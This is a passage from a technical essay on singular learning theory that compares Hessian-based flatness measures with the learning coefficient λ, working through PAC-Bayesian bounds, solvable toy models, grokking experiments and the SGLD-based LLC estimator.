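To obtain a flatness measure, let Q be a Gaussian centred on the trained parameter w*, with the same variance σ² in every direction. At a minimum of L_n with Hessian H, the second-order expansion gives

E_Q[L_n] − L_n(w*) ≈ ½ E_Q[(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)] = ½σ² trace(H).

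With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² centred on zero, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ½[dσ²/τ² + ‖w*‖²/τ² − d + d log(τ²/σ²)].

A wide Q has a small divergence but raises the average training loss. At a flat minimum, Q can be wider for the same increase in loss. This formalizes the description-length argument for flat minima.

The determinant comes from the same calculation if Q can have a different width along each eigenvector. Set t = n, and consider the sum of n times the loss increase and the divergence. When σ is much smaller than τ, the best single variance is d/(n trace(H)), and the terms that depend on n and H are

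(d/2) log n + (d/2) log(trace(H)/d).

With a separate variance 1/(nh_i) along each eigenvector, they become

(d/2) log n + ½ log det H,

which is the Laplace result. The trace thus appears when Q must be equally wide in all directions, and the determinant when its shape can match the basin. The first expression is never smaller than the second, and they are equal only if all curvatures are equal. For a basin with eigenvalues 0.01 and 4, the second terms are 0.70 and −1.61 nats, so the equal-width Gaussian overstates the cost by 2.3 nats.

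### The free energy as the best possible bound

Both Gaussian calculations restrict Q. Removing the restriction gives the free energy exactly. The posterior density is φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w))/Z_n, so for any Q

KL(Q‖posterior) = KL(Q‖P) + nE_Q[L_n] + log Z_n.

Since F_n = −log Z_n, rearranging gives

nE_Q[L_n] + KL(Q‖P) = F_n + KL(Q‖posterior).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q is the posterior. The minimum of the left-hand side over all Q is therefore F_n, whose leading complexity term is λ log n. Statisticians call this identity the Gibbs variational principle. Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020) use it in *Evidence bounds in singular models* to study λ with probabilistic arguments instead of the complex analysis in Watanabe's proofs.

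So the flatness terms in PAC-Bayesian bounds are restricted versions of the free energy F_n, from which λ comes. If Q ranges only over Gaussians, the minimum exceeds F_n by the divergence between the best Gaussian and the posterior. With the exact average loss, restricting Q can only overstate the free energy. Replacing the average loss with its second-order expansion can also understate the free energy, because the expansion ignores higher-order increases in the loss.

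The PAC-Bayesian guarantee is weaker than λ/n, even though the identity links their complexity terms. For general t, minimizing over Q gives about L_n(w*) + λ(log t)/t, and the bound adds t/(8n). Choosing t = n reproduces the ordinary free energy, but the added term is then 1/8 however large n is. For λ = 2 and n = 1,000, the best t is near 270, and the two terms total about 0.075, nearly forty times the 0.002 from Watanabe's theorem, even before adding the confidence term. The PAC-Bayesian bound holds with high probability for any data distribution, while λ/n is an asymptotic average under the conditions given earlier.

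### A quartic minimum with an adjustable width

The loss K = w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so ½σ² trace(H) is zero for every σ. Choosing σ by this formula would let Q spread to the width of the prior, and the penalty would not grow with n. The damped Laplace approximation fails in the same way.

The actual average loss is not zero. For a Gaussian of variance σ², the mean of w⁴ is 3σ⁴. With a prior that is constant near the minimum, the cost is

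3nσ⁴ − ½ log σ² + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives 6nσ² = 1/(2σ²), and hence

σ² = 1/√(12n).

Substituting this back gives

¼ + ¼ log(12n) + constant = ¼ log n + constant.

The coefficient of log n is ¼, the correct learning coefficient. The constant is also nearly right, since the exact free energy is only 0.05 nats lower for any n. At n = 10,000 the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.054, while the Hessian formula would allow a standard deviation as wide as the prior's.

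At the best width, n times the average excess loss is 3nσ⁴ = ¼, which equals λ. For K = w^(2k), the same calculation gives 1/(2k), again equal to λ. A flatness measure that averages the true loss over perturbations of suitable size therefore contains the learning coefficient. The Hessian-based version is inaccurate because it lets the perturbation shrink to zero before measuring the loss. This may explain why Cheng and colleagues found that sharpness computed from finite steps often predicted generalization better than the Hessian at the point itself, though their experiments did not test this explanation.

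The result also qualifies an argument by Lau and colleagues. They observe that their LLC estimator has the same form, up to a scaling factor, as a PAC-Bayesian flatness measure. Both average the loss increase over a distribution around w*. The flatness measure usually uses a Gaussian distribution, which they question because the posterior of a singular model is not Gaussian. At a quartic minimum, however, the best Gaussian still gives the correct λ even though the posterior is not Gaussian.

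### How far the restricted calculation extends

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove a more general result for losses that are already products of powers of the coordinates, the form that resolution of singularities produces. They replace the random training loss with its expected value, as in the calculation above, and restrict Q to distributions with independent coordinates, which statisticians call a mean-field approximation. They show that, for any number of parameters, the best such Q has n times its average loss plus its KL divergence from the prior equal to at most λ log n plus a constant.

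Their proof constructs a suitable Q by finding a coordinate whose ratio (q_j + 1)/(2k_j) equals λ and narrowing Q along it as n grows, while keeping a fixed spread along the others. For K = x²y⁴, Q narrows only along y. Since the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, narrowing one factor is enough to keep the average of nK bounded. Q's divergence from the prior then grows as ¼ log n.

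Requiring independent coordinates does raise the minimum variational free energy when m > 1. For two parameters, Bhattacharya and colleagues show that the mean-field minimum is λ log n plus a constant, without the term −(m − 1) log log n. The posterior for K = x²y² is large along both axes and small between them, which no distribution with independent coordinates can reproduce. The missing term is about 2.2 nats at n = 10,000 and 2.6 nats at n = 1,000,000. Its share of the total tends to zero, but very slowly.

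The theorem assumes the right coordinates, and finding them usually requires solving the problem that determines λ. The wrong coordinates can give too large a coefficient. For K = (x − y)², the minima form a diagonal valley and λ is ½. If x and y are independent under Q, the average of K is at least the sum of their variances, so both variances must shrink as 1/n. The complexity term is then log n instead of ½ log n, the same as for a regular model with two parameters. Using x − y and x + y as coordinates restores the correct coefficient.

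Bhattacharya and colleagues report a failure of this kind in a network that computes a·tanh(bx), with both weights between 0 and 1 and a true output of zero. A standard algorithm, which updates the distribution of one weight at a time, gave the correct slope of ½ only after they changed coordinates. Their transformation changes only b, so it keeps the weights independent and leaves the divergence unchanged if the prior is transformed too. The best value of the mean-field objective therefore depends on n in the same way in both coordinate systems, and the failure must come from how the algorithm searched for it.

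A Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance matrix can align itself with any straight valley, but not with a curved one. In the two-weight network with K = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the minima form a hyperbola. Let σ_a be the Gaussian's width across the valley at (1, 1) and σ_b its width along it. Because the valley bends, moving a distance b along the tangent takes the parameter off the valley by an amount proportional to b². The average loss is therefore of order σ_a² + σ_b⁴, and the widths must shrink as n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/4). The cost is

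½ log n + ¼ log n = ¾ log n,

compared with the correct ½ log n. At n = 10,000 the difference is 2.3 nats, a factor of ten in the evidence. Finite-width flatness measured with a Gaussian around one point can therefore give too large an exponent, even at minima where the rank of the Hessian gives the right one. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose learning a change of coordinates together with the independent distributions, which could in principle follow such a valley.

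### A covering-number bound

Muta and Imaizumi's bound applies to a parameter found by any training method. It uses a covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius τ that cover a set of functions. A set with a small covering number contains few substantially different functions, which limits how much training loss and population loss can differ.

Muta and Imaizumi consider the loss functions of all parameters within a distance δ of a global minimum of the population loss. For a suitably small δ, they prove that for τ > Cδ² the covering number is at most

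(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ),

where A and C are constants that depend on the minimum. In a comparable classical bound, the number of parameters d would take the place of 2λ.

The proof divides the directions around the minimum into r with positive curvature and d − r with none, and does not use low-loss volume. For the losses Muta and Imaizumi consider, which include log-likelihood losses, moving in a flat direction does not change the loss of any individual example to first order. Within the small ball, such moves change the loss function by at most a multiple of δ², and the condition τ > Cδ² absorbs this change. Only the r curved directions remain to be covered, which gives the bound with exponent r. In the last step, they use their inequality between r and 2λ to replace r with 2λ.

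The version with the Hessian rank is therefore at least as strong. In their regression example with 26 parameters, the minimum where all the redundant unit's weights are zero has r = 12 and 2λ = 14, so replacing r with 2λ loosens the bound there. The argument doesn't use anything that λ measures beyond the rank. Muta and Imaizumi present the theorem as support for the local learning coefficient as a measure of complexity, but it supports the rank just as well.

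From the covering number they derive a bound on population loss. With probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/(2B²)), every parameter in the ball satisfies

L(w) ≤ L_n(w) + 96√(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η,

where B is the largest possible loss in the ball. Their proof makes A at least 1. With A = B = 1, λ = 2 and n = 1,000, the square-root term is 6.1, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only when n is above 36,864. The term Cδ² does not shrink with n for a fixed ball, and the trained parameter must already lie near a global minimum of the population loss. Since A, B, C and δ can all differ between minima, a smaller λ does not by itself guarantee a smaller bound.

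### Skalse's objection

None of these theorems explains why the functions that neural networks learn from real data should have small λ. This is Joar Skalse's central complaint in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), where he says he does not believe that the theory offers any explanation of generalization in neural networks. A Bayesian learner favours functions with low λ, but that bias helps only if the true function is among them.

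In the λ/n theorem, λ is a property of the true distribution. The theorem gives the rate at which a learner approaches the truth, not a ranking of the functions that fit a particular training set. Suppose two functions have λ = 10 and λ = 12, and the second is true, with a population loss lower by 0.01. Ignoring constants, the complexity term of the free energy is lower for the first function by 2 log n, and the loss term is lower for the second by 0.01n. The posterior therefore gives more weight to the wrong function until n reaches about 1,460. If the first function were true, the same bias toward lower λ would help from the start.

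Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four. A commenter replied that many parameter settings give the zero polynomial, but was unsure which function had the lower learning coefficient λ. We can calculate λ for a simple model of that kind, in which the five coefficients of the polynomial are products of one, two, three, four and five separate parameters. Each coefficient contributes ½ to λ, whether its true value is zero or not. The total is 5/2 for every polynomial, so λ does not favour simple polynomials. Only the multiplicity m favours them, with m = 11 for the zero polynomial and m = 1 for a polynomial with no zero coefficients.

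Lau and colleagues respond to Skalse by distinguishing model complexity from model-independent complexity. λ measures model complexity, which is how much information it takes to make a particular model compute a function. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, is model-independent. In their w⁸ model, which mixes the identity function with a random lookup table, λ is eight times larger when the true function is the identity than when it is the table. By the λ/n theorem, the learner then needs eight times as many examples to reach a given excess loss. The theorem is correct in both cases, but λ is low for the table because the designer built the table into the model.

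Lau and colleagues concede Skalse's logical point. They also note that the link between λ and a learner's bias is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, though they suspect it holds for stochastic gradient descent too.

*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, takes a similar position on the dispute. Foré suggests that Skalse should have begun with the gap between what singular learning theory currently provides and what people want from a theory, such as finite-sample generalization and an account of double descent (test error that falls, rises and falls again as models grow). He also argues that Skalse's alternative explanation is itself an investigation of singular models, and that researchers could ask whether it gives upper or lower bounds on λ and ν.

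## Solvable models where the two measures disagree

In a few small models, one can calculate both the Hessian and the learning coefficient λ exactly and compare how the two accounts rank a pair of minima. The curvature-based account favours the minimum whose Hessian has the lower trace, top eigenvalue or determinant, while the degeneracy-based account favours the one with the lower λ. The accounts rank some pairs in opposite orders, and other pairs differ in only one of the two measures.

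### The free-energy difference between two regions

Let w_A and w_B be two minima, each with multiplicity 1, and let F_A and F_B be the free energies of small regions around them. Watanabe's formula gives

F_A − F_B = n(L_n(w_A) − L_n(w_B)) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n + bounded terms.

The region with the lower free energy has the larger share of the posterior, by a factor of e for each nat of difference. The formula for this difference multiplies the loss gap by n and the gap in the learning coefficient λ by log n. Curvature affects only the terms that stay bounded as n grows.

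*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives these terms for a linearized network. The constant is the same as in the corrected Laplace approximation for a smooth valley, and includes a pseudo-determinant and an integral of the prior along the valley.

As n grows, the order of the two free energies can reverse. The region with the lower loss eventually has the lower free energy, even if its λ is higher. If the losses are equal, the region with the lower λ eventually does, even if its walls are steeper. When the order switches sharply at a critical sample size, Cullen and colleagues call this a first-order Bayesian phase transition. They cite *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023), which used the local learning coefficient to characterize phase transitions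 in a toy model.

### Two basins with opposite rankings

Take two separate copies of the square −1 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, with excess losses

A: K = 0.01(x² + y²)

B: K = 100x².

Basin A is a shallow bowl, and basin B is a narrow trench that runs the length of the square. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0.02 and 0.02 for A, and 200 and 0 for B. A is therefore much flatter by both the trace (0.04 for A, 200 for B) and the top eigenvalue. But the learning coefficient λ is 1 for A and ½ for B, so B is the larger basin by that measure.

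The low-loss region of A is a disc of area 100πε when ε is at most 0.01. The low-loss region of B is a strip of width 0.2√ε and length 2, so its area is 0.4√ε.

| Tolerance ε | Volume of A | Volume of B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.14 | 0.04 | 79 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0314 | 0.004 | 7.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000314 | 0.0004 | 0.79 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000314 | 0.00004 | 0.079 |

The volumes are equal at ε ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The curvature constant, which Lau and colleagues call less significant than the exponent, is less significant here only below this tolerance. The crossover also depends on the length of the trench, which neither the Hessian nor λ measures. Doubling that length would make the volumes equal at a tolerance four times as large.

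The determinant is 0.0004 for A and zero for B, so it gives the same ranking as λ. It would still be zero if the walls of B were a million times steeper, because any flat direction makes the determinant zero. The damped determinant ranks A as the larger basin if the constant added to each eigenvalue is above about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and B if it is below.

Suppose the prior is uniform and the two minima fit the data equally well. Integrating exp(−nK) gives about 314/n for A and 0.354/√n for B. A has the larger share of the posterior until n reaches about 785,000. At n = 1,000, its share is 28 times B's.

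The switch to B also requires the two losses to match very closely. If the loss at the bottom of A is lower by δ, the free energy of B increases by nδ. B's advantage from its lower λ grows only as ½ log n, so it can overcome a δ of at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. With any larger gap, A has more posterior weight at every sample size.

The ranking changes again when the regions are compared by how well they predict. If a Bayesian learner uses only one of the two regions and the loss is a log-likelihood, the λ/n theorem gives an expected excess loss at n = 1,000 of about 0.001 in A and 0.0005 in B. B predicts better even though the posterior favours A, because the curvature constants affect a region's posterior share but not the leading term of its prediction error. With very little data, A predicts better. With ten examples, the learner in B has an expected excess loss of about 0.05, while the averaged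 predictions in A cannot have an excess loss above 0.02 because no point in A does.

### A valley where λ is constant

The two-weight linear network used earlier has λ = ½ at every minimum, but its curvature varies. With weights a and b, and dropping the factor ½, K = (ab − 1)². The non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum is 2(a² + b²). Since a² + b² ≥ 2ab = 2 on the hyperbola ab = 1, this eigenvalue is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 4. At (10, 0.1) it is about 200. Of the two measures, only curvature distinguishes these minima, regardless of the amount of data.

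The difference has no effect on new data, because all these minima compute the same function, but it does determine how much damage an error in the weights causes. If one adds independent noise of variance σ² to both weights, the average excess loss is exactly

σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴.

With σ = 0.1, this is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 1.0 at (10, 0.1). Curvature also limits gradient descent, which can settle at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by the top eigenvalue. This limit is 0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1).

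Adding weight decay, (α/2)(a² + b²) with α below 2, leaves only two minima, at a = b = ±√(1 − α/2). They are close to the points of lowest curvature, because curvature in this model is proportional to the squared size of the weights. The penalized loss has eigenvalues 4 − 2α and 2α at these minima, both positive, so its learning coefficient is 1 instead of ½. Singular learning theory instead treats the penalty as part of the prior, which stays fixed as n grows, so λ is still ½.

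### Three exact solutions of one regression

The losses in both of these examples were chosen by hand, but the same disagreements occur in a statistical model, Muta and Imaizumi's reduced-rank regression from earlier. It has 3 inputs, 10 outputs and one redundant hidden unit. The table adds the top eigenvalue and the trace at its three exact solutions. The redundant unit's non-zero weights, if any, form a vector of length 1.

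| Weights of the redundant unit | Top eigenvalue | Trace | Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights zero | 4 | 32 | 14 | 7 |
| Output weights zero | 4 | 46 | 21 | 10.5 |
| All zero | 4 | 26 | 12 | 7 |

The eigenvalues are calculated from the squared-error loss, assuming uncorrelated inputs with unit variance. All three solutions have the same top eigenvalue but different ranks and traces. λ is the same for the first and third solutions and different for the second.

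The tie in λ between the first and third solutions comes from fourth-order terms. Near the third solution, in suitable coordinates, the loss behaves like

‖s‖² + ‖u‖²‖v‖²,

where s has 12 coordinates, u has 9 and v has 2. Here u describes output weights of the redundant unit and v its input weights. The Hessian contains only the 12 quadratic directions, because the product is of fourth order. By the rules for sums and products, λ is 12/2 plus the smaller of 9/2 and 2/2, which gives 7.

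Moving away from the third solution along u, with v = 0, leads to solutions of the first kind. At these solutions ‖u‖² is positive, so the two directions in v become quadratic and the rank rises from 12 to 14. λ stays at 7 because those two directions already contributed to it at the third solution. Moving along v instead makes the nine directions in u quadratic, which gives rank 21 and λ = 10.5.

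The trace can also rank two of these solutions in the opposite order to λ. If the redundant unit in the second solution has input weights of length ℓ instead of 1, the trace is 26 + 20ℓ², while λ is 10.5 for every non-zero ℓ. At ℓ = 0.1 the trace is 26.2, which is below the first solution's 32, although the first solution's λ is 7. Nine of the 21 non-zero curvatures are then 0.02, so they add little to the trace, but each still adds 1/2 to λ.

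### Agreement, opposition and silence

In the other example from Muta and Imaizumi, the linear network with layers of 5, 3, 2 and 1 units, the measures agree on the order of the three minima. At each minimum, one weight matrix is zero and the other two have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Their formula gives λ = 1 if the output matrix is zero, 3/2 if the middle matrix is, and 5/2 if the input matrix is. The corresponding traces are 4, 6 and 10.

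Here the trace is always 4λ, because the minima lie in smooth valleys with quadratic walls, which makes λ half the Hessian's rank, and every non-zero curvature equals 2. More generally, if all non-zero curvatures equal h at every minimum of this kind, the trace is 2hλ and the two measures give the same ranking. The rankings can differ when curvatures vary in size or when the loss has important terms above second order.

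The table sorts pairs of exactly solved minima by how the two measures rank them. It includes a pair from the earlier worked examples, x²y⁴ and x²y² at the origin.

| Relation | First minimum | Second minimum | Lower trace | Lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Linear network, output matrix zero | Linear network, input matrix zero | First | First |
| Opposition | Basin A | Basin B | First | Second |
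| Opposition | Regression, input weights zero | Regression, output weights zero, input weights of length 0.1 | Second | First |
| λ equal | (1, 1) on the hyperbola | (10, 0.1) on the hyperbola | First | Neither |
| λ equal | Regression, all weights zero | Regression, input weights zero | First | Neither |
| Trace equal | x²y⁴ | x²y² | Neither | First |

In the regression and hyperbola rows, the two minima compute the same function, and so do the two linear-network minima. These pairs show that the measures differ, but they cannot show which one predicts generalization, because that requires minima that behave differently on new data.

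### Memorizing and generalizing solutions in quadratic networks

Grokking provides such minima. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as a move between two basins with near-zero training loss, from a memorizing one to a generalizing one with lower λ. They derive formulas for λ in both cases.

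The task is addition modulo a prime p, where the network must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. The network receives a and b as two lists of p numbers, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It has p outputs and k hidden units, which square their inputs. Each hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights.

For the generalizing solution, they count the directions in which a hidden unit's weights can change the function. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four has no effect, so at most 3p − 1 of its 3p directions matter. At a typical exact solution, the contributions of different units are independent if k is not too large, which gives

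λ = k(3p − 1)/2.

For the memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer is still random and only the output weights have adapted, so the network is linear in its pk output weights. They place λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pk/2 when k is above 2p − 1 and much smaller than p².

The upper limit is the exact value. Each hidden unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then squares the sum. Such squares span all functions of the pair (a, b), so fewer than p² random units almost surely compute linearly independent functions. Each output weight therefore contributes ½.

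At equal width, the generalizing solution therefore has the higher coefficient, contrary to the proposed explanation. With p = 53 and k = 1,024, as in the main experiment, λ is 27,136 for the memorizing solution and 80,896 for the generalizing one. The paper does not make this comparison.

The factor of about three comes from different assumptions about which weights can vary. The memorizing calculation lets p weights per hidden unit vary, and the generalizing one lets all 3p vary. If the first layer could also vary at the memorizing solution, the same count applied to the training loss would give both solutions the same coefficient, because the count does not depend on how well a solution generalizes.

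The generalizing formula also somewhat overestimates λ for this task. Adding a constant to a unit's weights for a and subtracting it from its weights for b never changes the unit's input, so each unit has one more direction that does not affect the loss than the formula assumes. There are also only p² possible inputs with p outputs each, so the Hessian rank cannot exceed p³, or 148,877, whereas the formula implies a rank of 161,792 at k = 1,024. With the rank capped at p³, λ is at most about 74,400, which is still 2.7 times the memorizing value.

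Cullen and colleagues note a possible exception, in which the generalizing solution uses only k_eff distinct, active hidden units. They put its λ at k_eff(3p − 1)/2, which is below the memorizing solution's λ if k_eff is less than about a third of k, or about 340 of 1,024 units. But this expression is half the Hessian rank, which is only a lower bound on λ. In the regression example, a redundant unit with all weights zero added 1 to λ without increasing the rank. The generalizing solution therefore needs a small k_eff to have the lower λ, but a small k_eff may not be enough.

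All the closed-form coefficients in the paper are half the rank of a Hessian. They can differ from the trace, but λ adds no information beyond the rank in any of these cases.

### Curvature and λ during grokking

In their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues tracked both measures during training and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. They trained the networks with weight decay on 40% of the 2,809 pairs of numbers. They estimated λ by sampling around each checkpoint and the Hessian trace from 100 random directions.

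Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low. The LLC estimate and the trace then both rose to a peak before the transition to generalization and fell afterwards. The fall in the LLC estimate is consistent with a move to a simpler basin, although the formulas do not predict it. The trace moved in the same way, so the estimate gave little information beyond curvature while generalization was changing.

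The measures diverged only after both accuracies had levelled off. The LLC estimate kept falling until it plateaued, while the trace began to rise. The two measures therefore ranked the trained networks in opposite orders, with the later network simpler by λ but sharper by curvature. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network's internal representation while sharpening the directions that remained. They conclude that curvature alone does not fully measure complexity. However, the networks classified equally well, so the divergence does not show that λ predicts generalization better.

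They also trained the networks with different learning rates and measured the severity of grokking by the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% validation accuracy. They found that higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower peak in the LLC estimate. They describe the link to singular learning theory as an interpretation, not a derivation. The theory's phase transitions occur as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking occurs over training time with a fixed data set.

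The experiments test the formula for the generalizing solution only weakly. The final LLC estimate grew linearly with both p and k, as the formula predicts, but the memorizing value pk/2 and the parameter count 3pk do too, so linear growth is consistent with all three. The growth with k also limits how widely the exception for unused hidden units can apply. Networks of every width eventually generalized, and Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is not just a small solution plus redundant units.

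Comparing the estimated values with the formulas would be a stronger test, but the estimates were too sensitive to the sampler's settings. For a single trained network, changing the step size and the strength of the penalty that keeps samples near the trained weights altered the estimate by orders of magnitude. Cullen and colleagues therefore kept these settings fixed and compared estimates only with one another.

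## Estimating the learning coefficient and checking it against known values

Exact values of λ are known for only a few families of models, so for trained networks researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. Lau and colleagues introduced the standard estimator. If the loss is quadratic throughout the sampled region, the estimate is a statistic of the Hessian, so it can add information beyond the Hessian only where higher-order terms affect the samples.

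### The sampling procedure

The estimator starts at the trained parameter w* and draws further parameters from a distribution whose density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours parameters with low training loss, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second is a Gaussian restraint of strength γ, which replaces the ball around w* in the definition of the local coefficient. The LLC estimate is

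λ̂ = nβ (average of L_n(w) over the samples − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/2)[nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + Gaussian noise of variance η,

where η is the step size. The early samples come from a chain that has not yet spread out, so they discard these and average the loss over the rest. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

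The volume law explains why the rise in loss gives λ. Suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ, and ignore the restraint and sampling noise. The density of samples with excess loss K is then proportional to K^(λ−1) exp(−nβK). So nβK follows a gamma distribution with mean λ, whatever β is.

### Why the temperature is 1/log n

Watanabe chose β = 1/log n in order to estimate the free energy from a single sampling run. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, sets out the argument. Let U(β) be the average of nL_n(w) at inverse temperature β. The free energy F_n is the integral of U(β) from β = 0 to β = 1. Since U falls steadily as β rises, F_n equals U at exactly one intermediate value β*. For large n,

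U(β) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ/β and F_n ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ log n,

so β* is approximately 1/log n. The value of U there is the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC). Subtracting nL_n(w*) from it and dividing by log n gives the LLC estimator.

A small β also reduces the effect of sampling noise, because the samples spread to parameters where real differences in loss exceed the fluctuations. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the minimum of nL_n is on average d/2 below its value at the population minimum. An estimate measured from the population minimum therefore averages (d/2)(1 − β), which is zero at β = 1 and 9% below the correct value of d/2 at β = 1/log n with n = 50,000. Measuring from the minimum of the training loss removes this bias in a regular model.

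For singular models, the random error shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by a factor of √2.

### What the estimator returns in a quadratic basin

If K = ½ Σ h_iu_i² wherever the sampler goes, each direction makes the contribution calculated earlier for rescaled networks, with the effective sample size N equal to nβ. Adding the directions gives

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i / (nβh_i + γ).

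The sum is David MacKay's effective number of parameters, which counts the directions that the data constrain more strongly than the prior does. A direction contributes nearly 1 when nβh_i is far above γ and nearly 0 when nβh_i is far below γ. Muta and Imaizumi note that this number never exceeds the Hessian rank r.

With a weak restraint, every direction with positive curvature contributes about ½ and the estimate tends to r/2. With a strong restraint it tends to

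nβ · trace(H)/(2γ),

which is an ordinary measure of sharpness. In a quadratic basin, γ therefore determines whether the estimator behaves like the Hessian's rank or like its trace.

For n = 50,000, nβ is about 4,620. With γ = 100, which Lau and colleagues used for a digit classifier and a small language model, a direction contributes half its full value at a curvature of 0.022. The contribution reaches 90% of the full value at a curvature of about 0.2 and 99% at about 2.

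The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. The shallow bowl compared earlier has eigenvalues (0.02, 0.02) and a learning coefficient of 1, while the narrow trench has eigenvalues (200, 0) and a learning coefficient of ½. With n = 50,000 and γ = 1, the formula gives 0.99 for the bowl and 0.50 for the trench, which is the same order as λ. With γ = 100, it gives 0.48 for the bowl and 0.50 for the trench, so the bowl appears slightly simpler, as it does when the two are ranked by trace.

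*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) gives evidence that LLC estimates on trained networks partly repeat this statistic. Shirodkar applied the formula to an approximate Fisher information matrix for each block of networks trained with seven optimizers, then compared the results with LLC estimates sampled within the same block. The rank correlation was 0.82 for the feed-forward parts and 0.79 for the attention parts, but only 0.29 for a simple count of rank or inactive units. Rank correlation measures agreement in order, so the values themselves could still differ.

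### When the estimate contains higher-order information

For the quartic loss K = w⁴, every Hessian statistic is zero, but the estimated learning coefficient without a restraint is exactly ¼. The restraint has little effect while γ is far below √(nβ), which is about 68 for n = 50,000. The table gives the contribution of a single direction at that sample size, ignoring sampling noise.

| Loss along the direction | Exact λ | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
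|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, curvature 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| Quadratic, curvature 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.489 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic, curvature 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.002 |
| Quartic, w⁴ | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.156 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 100, the quartic direction and the quadratic direction with curvature 0.01 give almost the same estimate, although their exact coefficients differ by a factor of two. A low estimate at one setting can therefore come from either degeneracy or weak curvature. Repeating the estimate with γ = 1 separates these two directions, but a quadratic direction with a curvature of about 0.0002 would then give nearly the same estimate as the quartic one.

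Shirodkar separates them with a different measurement, recording the Fisher information at distances t from the trained weights along a chosen direction. If the loss grows as t^(2k), the Fisher information grows as t^(2k−2), so the slope of a log-log plot is 2k−2, which gives k. The coefficient for that direction is 1/(2k). In small networks with one hidden unit set to zero, the method returned k = 2, 3 and 4 for the GELU, squared-ReLU and cubed-ReLU activations, matching the theoretical values.

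This method needs another procedure to find the direction first. The coefficients of separate directions also don't always add up to λ, because interacting directions follow the rule for products. Shirodkar therefore still recommends sampling for getting a single number for a large network.

### Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks

Testing the estimator requires networks with known λ. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession, with no activation function between them. It can compute only linear maps, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so the model is singular. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for its learning coefficient in 2024.

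If the network has N weight matrices, all its layers have width H, and the true map has rank r, the formula simplifies to

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + [(N + 1)s² + a(N − a)]/(4N),

where s = H − r and a is the remainder when N divides s. The first term is half the dimension of the set of matrices of rank r. The second comes from the unused capacity. If the widths differ, only the narrowest layers enter the second term.

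For width 10 and a true map of rank 4, the formula gives the following values.

| Weight matrices N | Parameters d | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 44 |
| 6 | 600 | 300 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 42.5 |

A single matrix is a regular model, so λ = d/2. Adding matrices increases the number of parameters but lowers λ until N reaches s, after which λ stays constant. An estimator that only tracked parameter count would fail this test.

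### The calibration by Lau and colleagues

Lau and colleagues generated random linear networks in six size groups, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters, with 54 to 100 networks in each. They drew the depths and widths at random and the weights from a standard normal distribution. Each matrix had a 50% chance of being replaced by one of random rank. They used data sets of 100,000 examples for the two smallest size groups and a million for the others. With γ = 1, they ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and used the last tenth of each.

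The estimates lay close to Aoyagi's values at every size. Lau and colleagues plot the estimates against the exact values, and also plot the relative error, but do not report an average error. They tuned the sampler once for each size group, and some chains diverged.

In a second test, they trained each network with 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and estimated λ at the minimum SGD found. Accuracy was similar to that in the first test. This matters because practitioners never know the population minimum and have to use the same data for training and estimation. However, the labels in both tests contained no noise, so the generating weights had zero loss on both the training set and the population. The tests therefore did not include the random differences between L_n and L that occur with real data.

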